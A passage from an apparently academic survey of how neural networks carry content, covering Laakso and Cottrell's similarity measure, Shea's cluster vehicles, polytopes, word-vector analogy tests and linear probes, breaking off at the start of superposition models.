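Churchland's evidence that real networks behave like this came from Laakso and Cottrell's 1998 conference paper, *How Can I Know What You Think?*, which they expanded into a journal article in 2000. Researchers had already measured distances between hidden activation vectors within a network. *Learned Categorical Perception in Neural Nets*, for example, describes the distances among eight lines in each of several networks. Laakso and Cottrell compared the distances in one network with those in another. For *m* inputs, each network has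 *m*(*m* − 1)/2 distances, and the measure of similarity is the correlation between the two lists. It is 1 if the lists match exactly and around 0 if they are unrelated. It is also 1 if every distance in one network is double the corresponding distance in the other, so the scale of the activations doesn't matter.

### The colour networks

Laakso and Cottrell trained small networks to sort colour samples into red, yellow, green, blue and purple, with one output unit for each colour. They had 627 samples, each with readings of its light at 61 wavelengths between 400 and 700 nanometres, and used 12 readings per sample in the first experiment. They presented the samples in four encodings, which they compared to the sense organs of different species.

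| Encoding | What the network receives for one sample | Input units |
|---|---|---|
| Real | the 12 readings, each scaled to between 0 and 1 | 12 |
| Binary | the same readings as eight-digit binary numbers | 96 |
| Gaussian | each reading spread over five units, with the most activity in the units nearest its value | 60 |
| Sequential | the sample's number in the list, from 001 to 627, with one unit per digit | 3 |

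The sequential encoding contains no measurements of light, but the samples were listed by colour, starting with 115 reds and then 120 yellows, so a sample's number gives some information about its category.

In the first experiment, Laakso and Cottrell trained five networks on each encoding, all with three hidden units but starting from different random weights. They used 523 samples for training and the other 104 to decide when to stop, then compared the hidden activations for all the samples. Networks with the same encoding always correlated above 0.87. Networks with different encodings correlated above 0.8 if the encodings were real, binary or Gaussian, and somewhat less if one was sequential.

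This is less surprising for some pairs of encodings than for others. Laakso and Cottrell also compared distances between the inputs themselves and found a correlation of nearly 1 between the real and Gaussian encodings, so networks using these two had almost the same senses by the experiment's standard. The binary inputs correlated at about 0.6 with both, while the sequential inputs were almost unrelated to the others. The sequential networks are therefore the hardest test of whether networks with different senses end up with the same arrangement.

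The second experiment used only the real encoding, now with all 61 readings, and a version of the sequential one. Laakso and Cottrell varied the number of hidden units from one to ten. Networks with one or two failed to learn the task. Those with three to ten had arrangements very similar to those of other networks with the same encoding, with an average correlation of 0.934 for each encoding. The hidden layers did more than copy their inputs, since the correlation between hidden and input distances averaged 0.232 for the real encoding and 0.333 for the sequential one. Laakso and Cottrell also trained ten more networks on each encoding, with five hidden units and different starting weights. The average correlation between these networks was 0.929 for the real encoding and 0.944 for the sequential one.

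However, the correlation between the two encodings was only about 0.3. Laakso and Cottrell thought this was most likely because they had trained these networks for less time, but they reported no test of this. The experiments therefore show convincingly that networks of different widths can arrange the same inputs alike. The evidence that networks with very different sensory encodings can do so is weaker and comes mainly from the first experiment.

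The networks also had the same five labels to learn. Training tends to bring samples with the same label together and push samples with different labels apart, so in every network distances within a colour will tend to be shorter than distances between colours. This alone can produce a substantial correlation. Two networks could then score well even if purple is closer to red in one and closer to blue in the other.

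### Neural spaces and semantic spaces

Fodor and Lepore replied in 1999 that the experiments addressed a different question from theirs. They distinguished a neural space, whose axes are neurons, from a semantic space, whose axes are properties such as hardness or nose width. Their challenge concerned minds with different semantic axes. Churchland had claimed that the new measure works despite differences in connections, sensory inputs and "neural" dimensionality. They added the emphasis to "neural" to show where he had changed the subject. In their view, he had explained how creatures with different numbers of neurons could be in similar brain states, which is like explaining how valves and transistors can both be amplifiers. They considered this a good question, but one that has nothing in particular to do with meaning.

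Fodor and Lepore also argued that matching brain states would not guarantee matching contents. Suppose my concept of a rock has a position on three axes, for hardness, colour and weight. You have the same axes and put rocks in the same place on them, but you also have an axis for animacy, and you think that rocks are livelier than turtles. My whole space fits inside yours, but it would be odd to conclude that we have similar concepts of a rock.

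This is a good objection to Churchland's remark about solids in a shared subspace, if he meant that we could ignore the remaining dimensions. It is less effective against Laakso and Cottrell's measure, which uses distances in the whole space. If you place rocks far along an animacy axis, their distances from turtles, feathers and everything else change, so the correlation between your distances and mine falls, and the measure detects the disagreement. But it can't be used to decide how much two people can disagree while still sharing the concept, which was the point of the Nebraska example.

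Fodor and Lepore also doubted that similarity of content would be enough for a theory of meaning. Lying in a coma on one's deathbed is similar to being dead, but "Nixon is dead" is false if Nixon is in a coma. Imitation diamonds are made to resemble diamonds, but someone who wants diamonds won't necessarily buy the imitations. And "brown" must contribute exactly the same thing to "brown dog" and "brown cat" for us to understand new phrases made of familiar words. Fodor and Lepore expected Churchland to reply that he had given up the traditional aims of a theory of meaning, and they compared that reply to selling a pig in a poke. When an effect comes in degrees, as with the faster recognition of related words, similarity is still the right thing to explain. But Fodor and Lepore's examples show that a theory also needs to specify when a vector represents death rather than something close to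 it.

### Whether distances determine content

Laakso and Cottrell agreed with Fodor and Lepore that, in Churchland's theory, representations get their meanings from their relations to each other. They disagreed only with the claim that we could never tell whether two spaces contain similar relations, and they were right, since they provided a way to tell. But inferring matching contents from matching distances assumes Churchland's theory, so the correlations can't also be evidence for it.

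Suppose a third network sorts sounds, and its activations for three notes are (1, 1), (4, 1) and (1, 7). The distances between these points are the same as in the colour networks, but this network doesn't represent colours. Churchland might answer that three points are too few, and that a network for sounds is very unlikely to match a network for colours at hundreds of points. This is plausible, so a match over many points is good evidence that two networks deal with the same subject. But if a sound network did match a colour network at that many points, it would still represent sounds, because sounds cause its activations and its outputs are about sounds.

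The method itself relies on such causes. To calculate the correlation, Laakso and Cottrell had to pair each point in one network with a point in the other, and they paired points that the same sample had produced. We can use the distances to measure how alike the two arrangements are, but we know that both are arrangements of colours from the samples that produced them.

The weights after the hidden layer also matter. In the network with two hidden units, red, orange and blue produced (1, 1), (4, 1) and (1, 7). An output unit connected only to the second hidden unit receives 1, 1 and 7, so it responds identically to red and orange. One connected only to the first receives 1, 4 and 1, so it responds identically to red and blue. Two networks could therefore have the same activations, and hence identical distance tables, but group the colours differently. Fodor and Lepore imagined a similar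 case, in which a group of neurons makes an animal flee. In a larger brain, the same activity in that group may cause something else or nothing, depending on which other neurons the group connects to.

Networks that compute the same function can also have different distances. Suppose we multiply the first unit's activation by ten and divide its outgoing weights by ten. Every later unit still receives the same total input, but the three distances change from 3, 6 and 6.7 to 30, 6 and 30.6. Their correlation with the original distances is about −0.3. The measure gives equal weight to a distance of 1 in every direction, but the network may be much more sensitive to some directions than to others.

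Matching distances show that two networks have vehicles with the same structure. Networks can differ in their units and weights but have the same arrangement of activations, which answers the worry that nothing inside different networks could be alike. The arrangement has content only if it also has the right connections to inputs and outputs. Shea, whose cluster proposal builds on Churchland's theory, holds that both help determine content.

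Whether networks with the same task share even this structure depends on the task. Townsend (2023), in *Representation in Neural Networks*, extended Laakso and Cottrell's method to a wider range of small networks. The colour networks had consistent arrangements that matched human judgements of colour similarity. In the networks that categorised faces, the arrangement of the categories could vary between networks and did not necessarily follow any intuitive similarity between the faces. Townsend takes the colour results to support structural resemblance, the view that an arrangement of activations represents a domain by having the same relations among its parts. The face results suggest a limit to that view. Training a network only to tell people apart may not determine which people it places closer together, so the distances between them may not represent anything.

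Neuroscientists now compare distance tables in a method called representational similarity analysis. Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini (2008) proposed it in *Representational Similarity Analysis* to deal with a practical version of Churchland's problem. It let them test a computer model against recordings of brain activity without deciding which unit corresponds to which cell or part of a scan. Researchers still dispute what a match shows. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues, in *Some pitfalls of measuring representational similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis*, argue that contradictory findings about whether artificial networks resemble primate vision could come from mistaken inferences about mechanism. Brown and Farivar, in *The topology of representational geometry*, object that comparing distances pair by pair can't capture the shape of a space. Lin and Kriegeskorte (2024),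 in *The topology and geometry of neural representations*, propose measures that take account of topology, the features of shape that stay the same under stretching and bending. The Transmitter's *Mind over metrics* calls the literature "hopelessly replete" with rival measures. Distance tables are also closely related to linear probes, because the full table, after a correction for noise, captures what a probe could read along any direction, according to *Statistical inference on representational geometries*.

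## Clusters and regions as vehicles, 2000 to 2022

Laakso and Cottrell's method compares whole arrangements of activation vectors. It does not identify which item in a layer carries the content "red" or "vowel", or determine when two inputs produce the same item. In *Content and its vehicles in connectionist systems*, Shea (2007) called on philosophers to be explicit about both points. He proposed that the vehicles in a hidden layer are clusters, groups of points that lie close together in activation space and far from other points. He had worked out this proposal at length in his 2003 thesis.

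In the thesis, Shea begins with what a description of vehicles should achieve. A network's weights already determine everything it does, but two networks trained on the same task usually end up with quite different weights, so a list of weights can't explain why both succeed. He looks for a description that meets four conditions:

1. It leaves out the particular activations and weights of any one network.
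2. It still captures something that could be the mechanism by which the network performs its task.
3. It can apply to other networks trained on the same task.
4. It helps to explain why the network gives correct answers for inputs outside its training set.

Vehicles do not have to combine like the words of a sentence, since that requirement would rule out networks by assumption. But the conditions count against treating each hidden unit as a vehicle, because units in different networks rarely respond to the same things, and Shea could not see how a list of what each unit responds to would explain why a network succeeds on new inputs.

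### Vowels and consonants in NETtalk

NETtalk, the pronunciation network that Churchland cited, illustrates the proposal. After training, we fix the weights, present the inputs again and plot the hidden activation vectors for those the network gets right. The points fall into two large clusters, vowels and consonants, with smaller clusters inside them. For Shea, the vowel cluster is a vehicle, and a smaller cluster inside it can be a vehicle with a more specific content.

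Shea uses networks' success on new inputs to argue that a cluster is more than a convenient summary of many activation vectors. Suppose NETtalk reads an unfamiliar word and pronounces its vowel correctly. Although the input pattern is new, the hidden activation vector falls in the vowel cluster, so the rest of the network processes it much as it processed the vowels in the training set. If this keeps producing correct answers, a better explanation than chance is that the new letter shares a property with the old ones, that the property matters for pronunciation, and that the cluster tracks it. Explaining the network's success this way attributes content to the cluster.

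The argument applies only if new inputs land in existing clusters, and Shea says experiments must establish how often they do. He cites several networks in which modellers observed this. He also describes a network that learned to separate photographs with tanks from photographs without them, then failed on a new batch. In the original batch, the tank photographs dated from the morning and the others from the afternoon, so the network had apparently learned to detect the light. This is an anecdote about an unpublished experiment, but it illustrates the link between failing to generalise and tracking the wrong property.

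According to Shea's definition, a cluster represents that the current input has a property that is common to the inputs that land in the cluster, distinguishes them from inputs that land in other clusters, and is causally or constitutively relevant to the task. "Vowel" meets all these conditions in NETtalk. The relevance condition is meant to exclude artificial contents, such as "red or blue or green or yellow" for a cluster that contains only red samples. Shea assumes that such a disjunction does not figure in any natural law, and leaves it to metaphysics to explain which properties figure in natural laws.

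The definition allows for error. The letter *y* is a vowel in "gym" and a consonant in "yes". If the network were given "yes" for the first time and its activation for the *y* fell in the vowel cluster, it would misrepresent the letter as a vowel and would probably pronounce it wrongly. Shea notes that the output could still be right by luck, if a later mistake cancelled the earlier one. The hidden layer and the output can therefore be wrong independently of each other.

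An answer counts as correct only because the modellers decided what the output units stand for, and Shea accepts that the contents of the hidden-layer clusters derive from that decision. NETtalk's output units stood for features of articulation, such as voicing, and a phoneme was a combination of these features. Shea instead describes each unit as standing for one phoneme, with nothing to mark which phonemes are vowels. The distinction between vowels and consonants was therefore closer to what the network had to learn than he suggests.

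Two of Shea's other examples are better evidence that a hidden layer can learn properties that are absent from the training labels. Geoffrey Hinton trained a network to answer questions about family relationships, and it became sensitive to people's age and nationality. Jeffrey Elman trained one to predict the next word in a text, giving each word an arbitrary binary code. Its hidden activations separated nouns from verbs, animate nouns from inanimate ones, and words for humans from words for animals. Elman's result fits the cluster proposal well. Hinton's supports Shea's view less clearly, because Hinton could read some of the properties off single hidden units.

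### A modest and a radical version

Shea offers two versions of the proposal. In the radical one, all the activation vectors in a cluster count as the same vehicle. A digital computer similarly treats every voltage between 0 and 1.4 volts as a 0 and every higher voltage as a 1. The analogy is imperfect because a network's later layers may respond to differences within a cluster. Shea concedes that the radical version would then need a second, finer level of vehicles.

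In the modest version, the basic vehicles are the vectors at the centres of the clusters, and every other activation vector is a combination of them. Suppose the centre for hairy animals is (1, 1) and the centre for pets is (1, −1). A hairy pet then produces their sum, (2, 0). If an experimenter removes everything along the hairy direction, (1, −1) remains, and Shea predicts that the network will treat the animal as it treats other pets. He reports no experiment testing this.

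Both versions start from clusters, but the modest one describes a layer using sums of vectors, much as the linear representation hypothesis does. It also inherits a problem from Smolensky's work, because many different sets of vectors describe the same points equally well. Shea limits the choice by requiring most of the basic vectors to correspond to regions that activations occupy.

### The same clusters in different networks

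Fodor and Lepore had argued that hidden layers with different numbers of units cannot have states with the same content. They compared adding a unit to adding a condition, which changes the meaning when "wet and drinkable" becomes "wet, drinkable and H₂O". Shea replies that the comparison assumes that each unit has a meaning. If clusters are the vehicles, a layer with three units and a layer with ten can each have a cluster for red and a cluster for blue, and the definition can give both red clusters the same content.

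It also avoids holism. Shea uses the distances between points to decide which points belong together, but those distances don't help determine what a cluster represents. If red lies near purple in one network and near yellow in another, both red clusters can still represent red. Two networks can therefore represent the same things without having matching distance tables. Shea does regard a match as sufficient for sameness of content when the networks form clusters and share a task.

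Fodor and Lepore had also argued that similarity of content makes no sense without identity of content. Shea agrees, and he defines identity of content as two clusters representing the same property. But this answers Fodor and Lepore for a narrower class of states than they had in mind. A cluster represents something complete, such as "this sample is red", about whatever the network is currently processing. It can't contribute the concept of a rock to the thought that rocks are livelier than turtles. Shea calls this perhaps the most important limit on extending the theory to people.

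Clusters also have an advantage in explaining learning. A network has units and activations before training, when its weights are random, so anyone who assigns a content to every unit must also assign contents to the untrained network. Shea considers this absurd. On his account, new vehicles form as training pulls the points into clusters.

Shea later used this against a dilemma from Fodor, in *Representational Development Need Not Be Explicable-By-Content*. Connectionists hold that representations are distributed, and Fodor asked what they are distributed over. If it is neurons, connectionism is only a claim about how brains implement thoughts, and if it is other representations, connectionism is the familiar idea of building complex concepts from simple ones. Shea answers that representations can be distributed over units that represent nothing individually. In Laakso and Cottrell's binary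 encoding, for example, a unit that carries one digit from the middle of a number has no obvious meaning of its own. Single units do correlate with many things, even before training, but Shea assumes all sides agree that correlation alone is not representation.

### Whether similar treatment requires proximity

Shea argues that clusters have priority over other structures in a layer because the network must eventually give the same output for all inputs of the same kind. He claims that the only way to ensure that the next layer treats these inputs alike is to bring their activation vectors close together.

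The film-review layer is a counterexample. The two favourable reviews had activations (8, −1) and (0, 5), and the two unfavourable ones (7, −4) and (−1, 2). The favourable reviews are 10 apart, while the "accomplished" review is only about 3.2 from the "tedious" one. Cluster analysis would therefore group the formal reviews together and the informal ones together. But a later unit with weights 0.6 and 0.8 receives 4 from both favourable reviews and 1 from both unfavourable ones. If it becomes active above 2.5, it responds to both favourable reviews, despite the distance between them, and to neither of the unfavourable reviews nearby.

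Shea grants that weights can draw distant points together, and that this must happen somewhere for the network to succeed, but he claims that only proximity guarantees similar treatment whatever the weights are. This is roughly right. If a unit's incoming weights form a vector of length one, two points a distance *d* apart produce totals that differ by at most *d*. But the weights no longer change after training, and we want to explain what this network does with the weights it has, so what would happen with other weights is irrelevant. The guarantee is also weak if the weights are large, since weights ten times as large can make the difference ten times as great.

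Shea holds that a network can classify a new input correctly only if the input lands in an existing cluster. In the same example, a new favourable review that is even more formal than the others might produce (16, −7). The nearest of the four existing reviews is the review of the tedious film, about 9.5 away, but the later unit receives 0.6 × 16 − 0.8 × 7 = 4 and responds correctly. Classifying new inputs correctly is therefore evidence of some shared internal state, but does not show that the state is a cluster.

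Shea considers a refinement that would help, which he calls processing topography analysis. We measure how much a small movement from each point in activation space would change the next layer's response, and draw boundaries where the response changes sharply. We then split any cluster that crosses a boundary and merge clusters that lie on the same side of it, while checking that the results have reasonably simple contents. In the film-review layer, this would replace the formal and informal clusters with a favourable and an unfavourable region. But it gives up much of the original idea, because two points can now share a vehicle however far apart they are, if no boundary separates them.

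### Polytopes

Feraz Azhar made a rival proposal, based on boundaries that come from the weights, in *Philosophical Psychology* in 2016. He argued that the vehicles of informational content in feedforward networks are polytopes, which are regions with flat sides, like polygons in a plane. He defined their contents using mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another.

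To see where polytopes come from, suppose that two units follow the film-review layer, and that each turns negative totals into zero:

- verdict unit = 0.6 × unit 1 + 0.8 × unit 2 − 2.5
- style unit = 0.8 × unit 1 − 0.6 × unit 2 − 2

| Review | Activations | Verdict unit | Style unit | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accomplished film | (8, −1) | 1.5 | 5 | 1, 1 |
| "loved it" | (0, 5) | 1.5 | 0 | 1, 0 |
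| Tedious film | (7, −4) | 0 | 6 | 0, 1 |
| "want my money back" | (−1, 2) | 0 | 0 | 0, 0 |

Each of the two units switches on when the input crosses a straight line, and the two lines divide the plane into four polytopes. The code records which units are on. Within one polytope, each later activation is either zero or a weighted sum plus a constant, so this step of the network is linear apart from the constant. Units in later layers add boundaries, and the number of polytopes can grow exponentially with the number of units.

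Polytopes have exact boundaries, which clusters often lack, and the boundaries fall where the processing changes. However, the two favourable reviews are in different polytopes, though their codes share the first digit. A theory that counts each polytope as a separate vehicle therefore doesn't capture their shared verdict unless it also groups polytopes together. Polytopes and correlations both exist before training, so if it is absurd to give contents to an untrained network, a region must do more than exist and carry some information to count as a vehicle.

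Researchers studying the internal workings of AI models developed a similar idea in 2022 under the name "polytope lens". They saw two problems with treating features as directions. First, in superposition, a network stores more features than a layer has dimensions, on directions that are not quite perpendicular. Activity along one of these directions also registers on others, so it is hard to give each direction a single meaning. Second, if features are directions, lengthening an activation vector should make its features stronger without changing which features they are. In a nonlinear network this can fail. If we multiply the activations for the tedious film by three, we get (21, −12), and the verdict unit receives 0.6 × 21 − 0.8 × 12 − 2.5 = 0.5, so the unit switches on and the review now counts as favourable. When the researchers scaled up the hidden activations that a picture of a cougar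 produced in an image classifier, the network classified the picture as a cheetah.

The researchers concluded that a direction keeps the same meaning only within some range, and hoped that polytope boundaries would mark that range. Neighbouring polytopes usually differ in whether one unit is on, so the network transforms points in them in almost the same way. They therefore proposed that a feature might be a group of neighbouring polytopes. They tested three predictions on InceptionV1, an image classifier, and GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI.

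The first prediction was that small regions would have a single meaning even where directions had several. Most clusters of activations did have a single meaning, such as a type of animal in InceptionV1 or strings of DNA code in GPT-2. Even clustering the codes alone produced meaningful groups. But 64 directions extracted from one layer of GPT-2 small also had largely single meanings, so the experiment gave no strong reason to prefer polytopes.

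They also predicted that boundaries would be denser between images of different classes than between images of the same class. To measure density, they counted the units that were on for one image and off for the other, and divided that count by the distance between the two activation vectors. The prediction was correct, though the difference was small. The difference was more robust in higher layers, which respond to more abstract properties of an image.

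The last prediction was that scaling a vector would change its meaning where the vector crossed many boundaries, and the evidence for this was mixed. The researchers found a dense shell of boundaries when they made vectors shorter. When they made vectors longer, the network often changed its classification in regions with few boundaries. Polytope boundaries seemed to mark the lower end of the range of lengths in which a direction keeps its meaning, but not the upper end.

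Other researchers raised several difficulties with the polytope lens. One was that transformers rescale the residual stream each time a layer reads from it. Rescaling preserves a vector's direction but could move the vector into a different polytope, so training should favour features that survive rescaling. The lens's proponents found this plausible, but replied that each layer is still nonlinear and that an explanation of the network probably has to account for that nonlinearity. A critic answered that the direction view already allows for nonlinear steps. On that view, directions have meanings before and after such a step, and the step can produce new meaningful directions from old ones. The verdict unit does this when it turns a position in the plane into a single activation.

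A further problem is how to break polytopes into parts. If "duck" and "sunny day" are directions, a picture of a duck on a sunny day can be represented as their sum, but it is unclear what the equivalent operation on polytopes would be. The proponents acknowledged this problem and noted that clustering allows only one feature to be active at a time. They suggested looking for directions in the space of codes, though they expected such directions to interfere with each other. These objections do not affect their most modest claim, that a direction's meaning may hold only within a certain range of activations.

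### Structural resemblance

Clusters and polytopes are both regions. A region can represent red wherever it is, but on a structural resemblance theory, its location matters. In *Connectionism, Analogicity and Mental Content*, O'Brien (1998) argued that processing in neural networks is so closely tied to the vehicles of representation that connectionism is committed to a resemblance theory of content. He and Jon Opie later developed such a theory, on which a network could represent that orange is more similar to red than to blue by placing orange closer to red.

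Written words don't work like this, since nothing in the spelling of "orange" makes it closer to "red". *Deep Systematicity and Connectionist Representation* presents it as a general advantage of trained networks that the form of each representation reflects properties of what it represents. Shea objected in 2013 that it is extremely easy for some correspondence to exist between a set of representations and the things they represent. A resemblance theory therefore has to specify which relations count and what connects them to one domain rather than another.

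Townsend used his colour and face networks to evaluate these accounts. He compared the colour networks with human judgements, and he compared the arrangement of their hidden activations with the arrangement of the inputs and with the hidden layers of other networks, including some trained on different domains. The match with human judgements favours structural resemblance, but the cluster theory more easily accommodates the face networks, whose arrangements varied. If two networks sort the same faces into the same groups, Shea's definition can give their clusters the same contents even when the clusters lie in different places.

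The colour results are compatible with the cluster theory, which allows clusters to be arranged in any way. They also don't establish that the networks use the arrangement. Samples of similar colours reflect similar light, so they may produce nearby activation vectors even if the later weights only respond to which cluster a vector is in. To test between the theories, an experimenter could move the red cluster, adjust the later weights to preserve the classifications, and look for any change in how the network generalises. If nothing changed, that network would not be using the distances between clusters.

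### Internal and external individuation

Clusters raise the question of whether the vehicles in a network depend only on the network. Shea argued in his thesis that we must be able to specify the vehicles in internal terms. If representations are real causes, he reasoned, then something inside a thinker must be alike when the thinker has two thoughts with the same content. He admitted that we need samples from the environment to find the clusters, but argued that we can then describe the relevant regions of activation space without mentioning the samples.

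By 2013, when he described the machine that can serve either to multiply or to add, Shea held that vehicles are individuated partly by external factors. He still required every vehicle to correspond to a real internal property, but the environment now helped determine which internal properties count as vehicles. In the thesis, its main role was to help us find them.

Clusters seem to support the later view. The four film reviews form a formal and an informal cluster because none of them is moderately formal. If we added many reviews with intermediate degrees of formality, their points would fill the gap and the two clusters would merge, even though the weights had not changed. The number of clusters therefore depends on which reviews we choose as well as on the network. By contrast, the weights fix every boundary between polytopes, whatever the inputs. But a large network has far more polytopes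 than anyone could treat as separate vehicles, and we need facts about the inputs and the task to decide which of them belong together.

Shea thinks this external element does not make vehicles less real, because their explanatory benefits require only that each vehicle corresponds to something inside the system. One benefit is that an error at one step should affect only the later steps that rely on it. If NETtalk puts a consonant in the vowel region, we can trace the error from the hidden layer to the wrong sound, even if facts about English spelling helped to determine that the region is a vehicle.

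## Word vectors, linear probes and superposition, 2013 to 2022

The idea that directions represent content entered machine learning through research on words. Smolensky had subtracted one imagined pattern from another to look for a vector that represented coffee. In 2013, Tomas Mikolov and colleagues did something similar with vectors that networks had learned from text.

### Adding and subtracting words

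A word vector, or embedding, is a list of numbers, often a few hundred, that represents one word. A network can learn such vectors by predicting words from the words around them, so words that occur in similar contexts end up with similar vectors. Mikolov and colleagues noticed that the differences between the vectors in different word pairs could also be similar. *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (2013) gives the best-known example. If we take the vector for "king", subtract the one for "man" and add the one for "woman", the word vector closest to the result is the one for "queen".

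Suppose "man" is (1, 1), "woman" (1, 3), "king" (4, 1) and "queen" (4, 3) in an invented two-dimensional space. Going from "man" to "woman" adds (0, 2), and adding (0, 2) to "king" gives (4, 3), which is "queen". Researchers call the difference (0, 2) an offset. If all such pairs had parallel offsets, their shared direction would be a candidate vehicle for gender.

Real offsets never match exactly, so the method looks for the nearest word. It measures nearness by cosine similarity, the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths, which depends only on the angle between them. Mikolov and colleagues also compiled what is now known as the Google analogy test, which has 8,869 semantic questions, such as which country goes with a capital, and 10,675 syntactic ones, such as which plural goes with a noun. Any word in the vocabulary can be the answer, so guessing would score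 almost nothing. *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies* (Linzen, 2016) reports about 60% accuracy for vectors trained with word2vec, the software from Mikolov's group. Lee and colleagues report 75% for GloVe, another set of word vectors, from 2014.

Accuracy differs greatly between the relations that these averages combine. Two categories of the Google test cover the same relation, between capitals and countries, and together make up 57% of the semantic questions. Gladkova, Drozd and Matsuoka (2016), in *Analogy-based Detection of Morphological and Semantic Relations With Word Embeddings*, therefore built a more balanced test, BATS, with 50 word pairs for each of 40 relations. The GloVe vectors they trained scored 80.4% on the Google test but only 28.5% on BATS.

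Inflections, such as "strong" and "stronger", were the easiest relations overall. Word formation, such as "life" and "lifeless", was much harder, and accuracy reached 20% in only three of its ten categories. Gladkova and colleagues also tested vectors they had computed without a neural network, from counts of which words occur together. The best set of these scored 22.1% overall, and its accuracy was high and low on much the same relations. With this set, the offset method correctly answered 77% of the questions about capitals and none of those about animals' shelters, such as "fox" and "den". The regularities therefore seem to come more from the statistics of text than from anything peculiar to neural networks.

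### What an analogy score measures

The score also depends on excluding the three words in the question from the possible answers, as researchers normally do. When Linzen allowed them, the nearest word was the starting word ("king" in the example) in 93% of cases and the second word of the given pair ("woman") in another 5%. A person would rule out these words too, but the exclusion means that a high score is not due to the geometry of the vectors alone.

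The invented vectors below show how a correct answer can arise without a shared offset.

| Word | Vector | Angle from the first axis |
|---|---|---|
| banana | (2, 6) | 72° |
| bananas | (3, 6) | 63° |
| dog | (6, 2) | 18° |
| dogs | (6, 3) | 27° |

The offset from "banana" to "bananas" is (1, 0), and the offset from "dog" to "dogs" is (0, 1). Adding the first offset to "dog" gives (7, 2), which has an angle of 16°. The nearest word is "dog", but the rule excludes it, and the next nearest is "dogs". The answer is counted as correct even though the two offsets are perpendicular. Subtracting the first offset also works, since (5, 2) has an angle of 22° and "dogs" is again the nearest word once "dog" is excluded.

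Linzen tested the method with this kind of comparison. On plurals, choosing the nearest neighbour of the starting word gave 70% correct answers, and subtracting the offset instead of adding it gave 45%. If both directions use the same offset, reversing the questions should not change accuracy, but accuracy fell by 11 percentage points on average. It fell from 69% to 17% for American cities and their states, where a fall is expected because several cities share a state and their offsets to it can't all be the same. The offset method still beat the simple baselines in every category, by a wide margin in some, so part of its success came from the offsets.

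Fournier, Dupoux and Dunbar (2020), in *Analogies minus analogy test*, separated these contributions algebraically. Ignoring vector lengths, the score for a candidate answer is the sum of three dot products. In the example, the similarity of "dog" and "dogs" contributes 42, the similarity of the two offsets contributes 0, and the similarity of "dog" and the "banana" offset contributes 6. They add up to 48, the dot product of (7, 2) and (6, 3). In word2vec vectors, Fournier and colleagues found that the similarity within the pair was the largest of the three on average. The two offsets were usually less similar to each other, though their average similarity was positive for every relation in BATS. The offsets were also about as long as the word vectors, unlike the short offsets in the example. With hundreds of dimensions, adding a long offset can move away from every word in the vocabulary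 and still leave the starting word the nearest.

Parallel offsets are not enough to show that word vectors represent a relation. Suppose France is at (0, 0), China at (0, 1), Paris at (10, 0) and Beijing at (10, 1). The correct pairs have identical offsets, but wrongly pairing France with Beijing and China with Paris also gives nearly parallel offsets, (10, 1) and (10, −1), with a cosine similarity of 0.98. This is because the countries lie in one region and the capitals in another, so the offset from any country to any capital points in roughly the same direction. Such vectors might only distinguish capitals from countries, without representing which capital belongs to which country.

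Fournier and colleagues therefore compared the offsets of correct pairs with those of shuffled pairs. Their measure is 0.5 if the correct offsets are no more parallel than the shuffled ones, and 1 if the two groups separate perfectly. Several widely used sets of vectors passed this test for relations in BATS. Fournier and colleagues concluded that the standard analogy test is flawed but that the vectors do encode linguistic regularities. *Discovering linguistic (ir)regularities in word embeddings through max-margin separating hyperplanes* (2020) reaches a similar conclusion with a different method. It describes the offsets as diverse but recovers regularities from them with separating hyperplanes, the flat boundaries that a linear probe with a threshold defines.

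These results favour the weak form of the linear representation hypothesis for some relations, since correct pairs share part of a direction. They are hard to reconcile with a strict reading on which "dog" and "dogs" differ only along the plural direction. As in Smolensky's coffee example, the result of the subtraction depends on the context.

### Whether the probe or the network does the work

Word vectors are only the first step of a language model. To find out what the later layers represent, researchers fit linear probes to their activations while keeping the network's weights fixed. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) credits Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio with showing in 2016 that probes could extract features, such as the presence of a cat or a dog, increasingly well from deeper layers of vision models. We would expect this if we think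 of a classifier as gradually rearranging its inputs until its last layer can separate them with a weighted sum.

However, a probe learns from labels, so it may succeed because of what it has learned rather than because of how the network arranges its activations. In the film-review layer, there are 16 ways to divide the four reviews into two groups, including those that leave one group empty. A weighted sum with a threshold can reproduce all but the two that group the accomplished film with the refund and the film the viewer loved with the tedious one. A probe can therefore find almost any distinction among these four reviews, including many that would serve no purpose in a network. In a layer with 4,000 units, a probe can usually fit any labels for 4,001 inputs.

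Researchers guard against this by testing the probe on new inputs, but that is not always enough with language. If "dog" is a noun in both the training and test sentences, a probe might just memorise that the activations for "dog" go with the label "noun". John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed a way to measure this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). In a control task, the experimenter gives each word an arbitrary label, so that "dog" might always be in class 3 and "run" in class 7, and trains the same kind of probe to predict the labels. Because the labels are arbitrary, the probe can succeed only by memorising them. Hewitt and Liang defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

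Suppose a linear probe identifies parts of speech with 95% accuracy and the arbitrary classes with 65%, while a probe with its own hidden layer scores 95% and 90%. These figures are invented, but the pattern resembles what Hewitt and Liang found. The second probe could have done nearly as well on parts of speech by memorising words, so its accuracy there is weaker evidence about the network. This is a reason to prefer simple probes whether or not the linear representation hypothesis is true.

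A control task tests only whether the probe is memorising. The later weights might still not use the information the probe decodes, as with the verdict in the film-review layer, and an experimenter has to change the activations to find out.

### More features than dimensions

Researchers use both the offset method and linear probes to look for one feature at a time. A layer with *m* units has only *m* mutually perpendicular directions, which may be too few if the layer represents thousands of features as directions. Elhage and colleagues studied this problem in *Toy Models of Superposition*.

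They take the hypothesis to include both linearity and decomposability, the claim that we can describe a network's representations in terms of features that we can understand independently of each other. They also give three reasons to expect linearity. First, a unit that compares its input with a template naturally becomes more active the better the match, so the degree of match is represented along a line. Second, a unit in the next layer can pick out a feature in a single step if the feature has its own direction. Third, what a network learns about one direction can carry over to inputs far from its training examples, as when the later unit in the film-review layer responded correctly to an unusually formal review.

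Elhage and colleagues found it hard to define a feature. If any function of the input counted, "cat plus car" would be as good a feature as "cat". Counting only properties that people understand would exclude properties a network might learn before we understand them. Their working definition of a feature is a property of the input to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron, which they admit is slightly circular.

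Their toy model avoids the difficulty because the experimenters invent the features. Its input *x* is a list of *n* feature strengths. The network compresses the list into *m* hidden activations, *h* = *Wx*, where *m* is smaller than *n*, and then tries to rebuild it:

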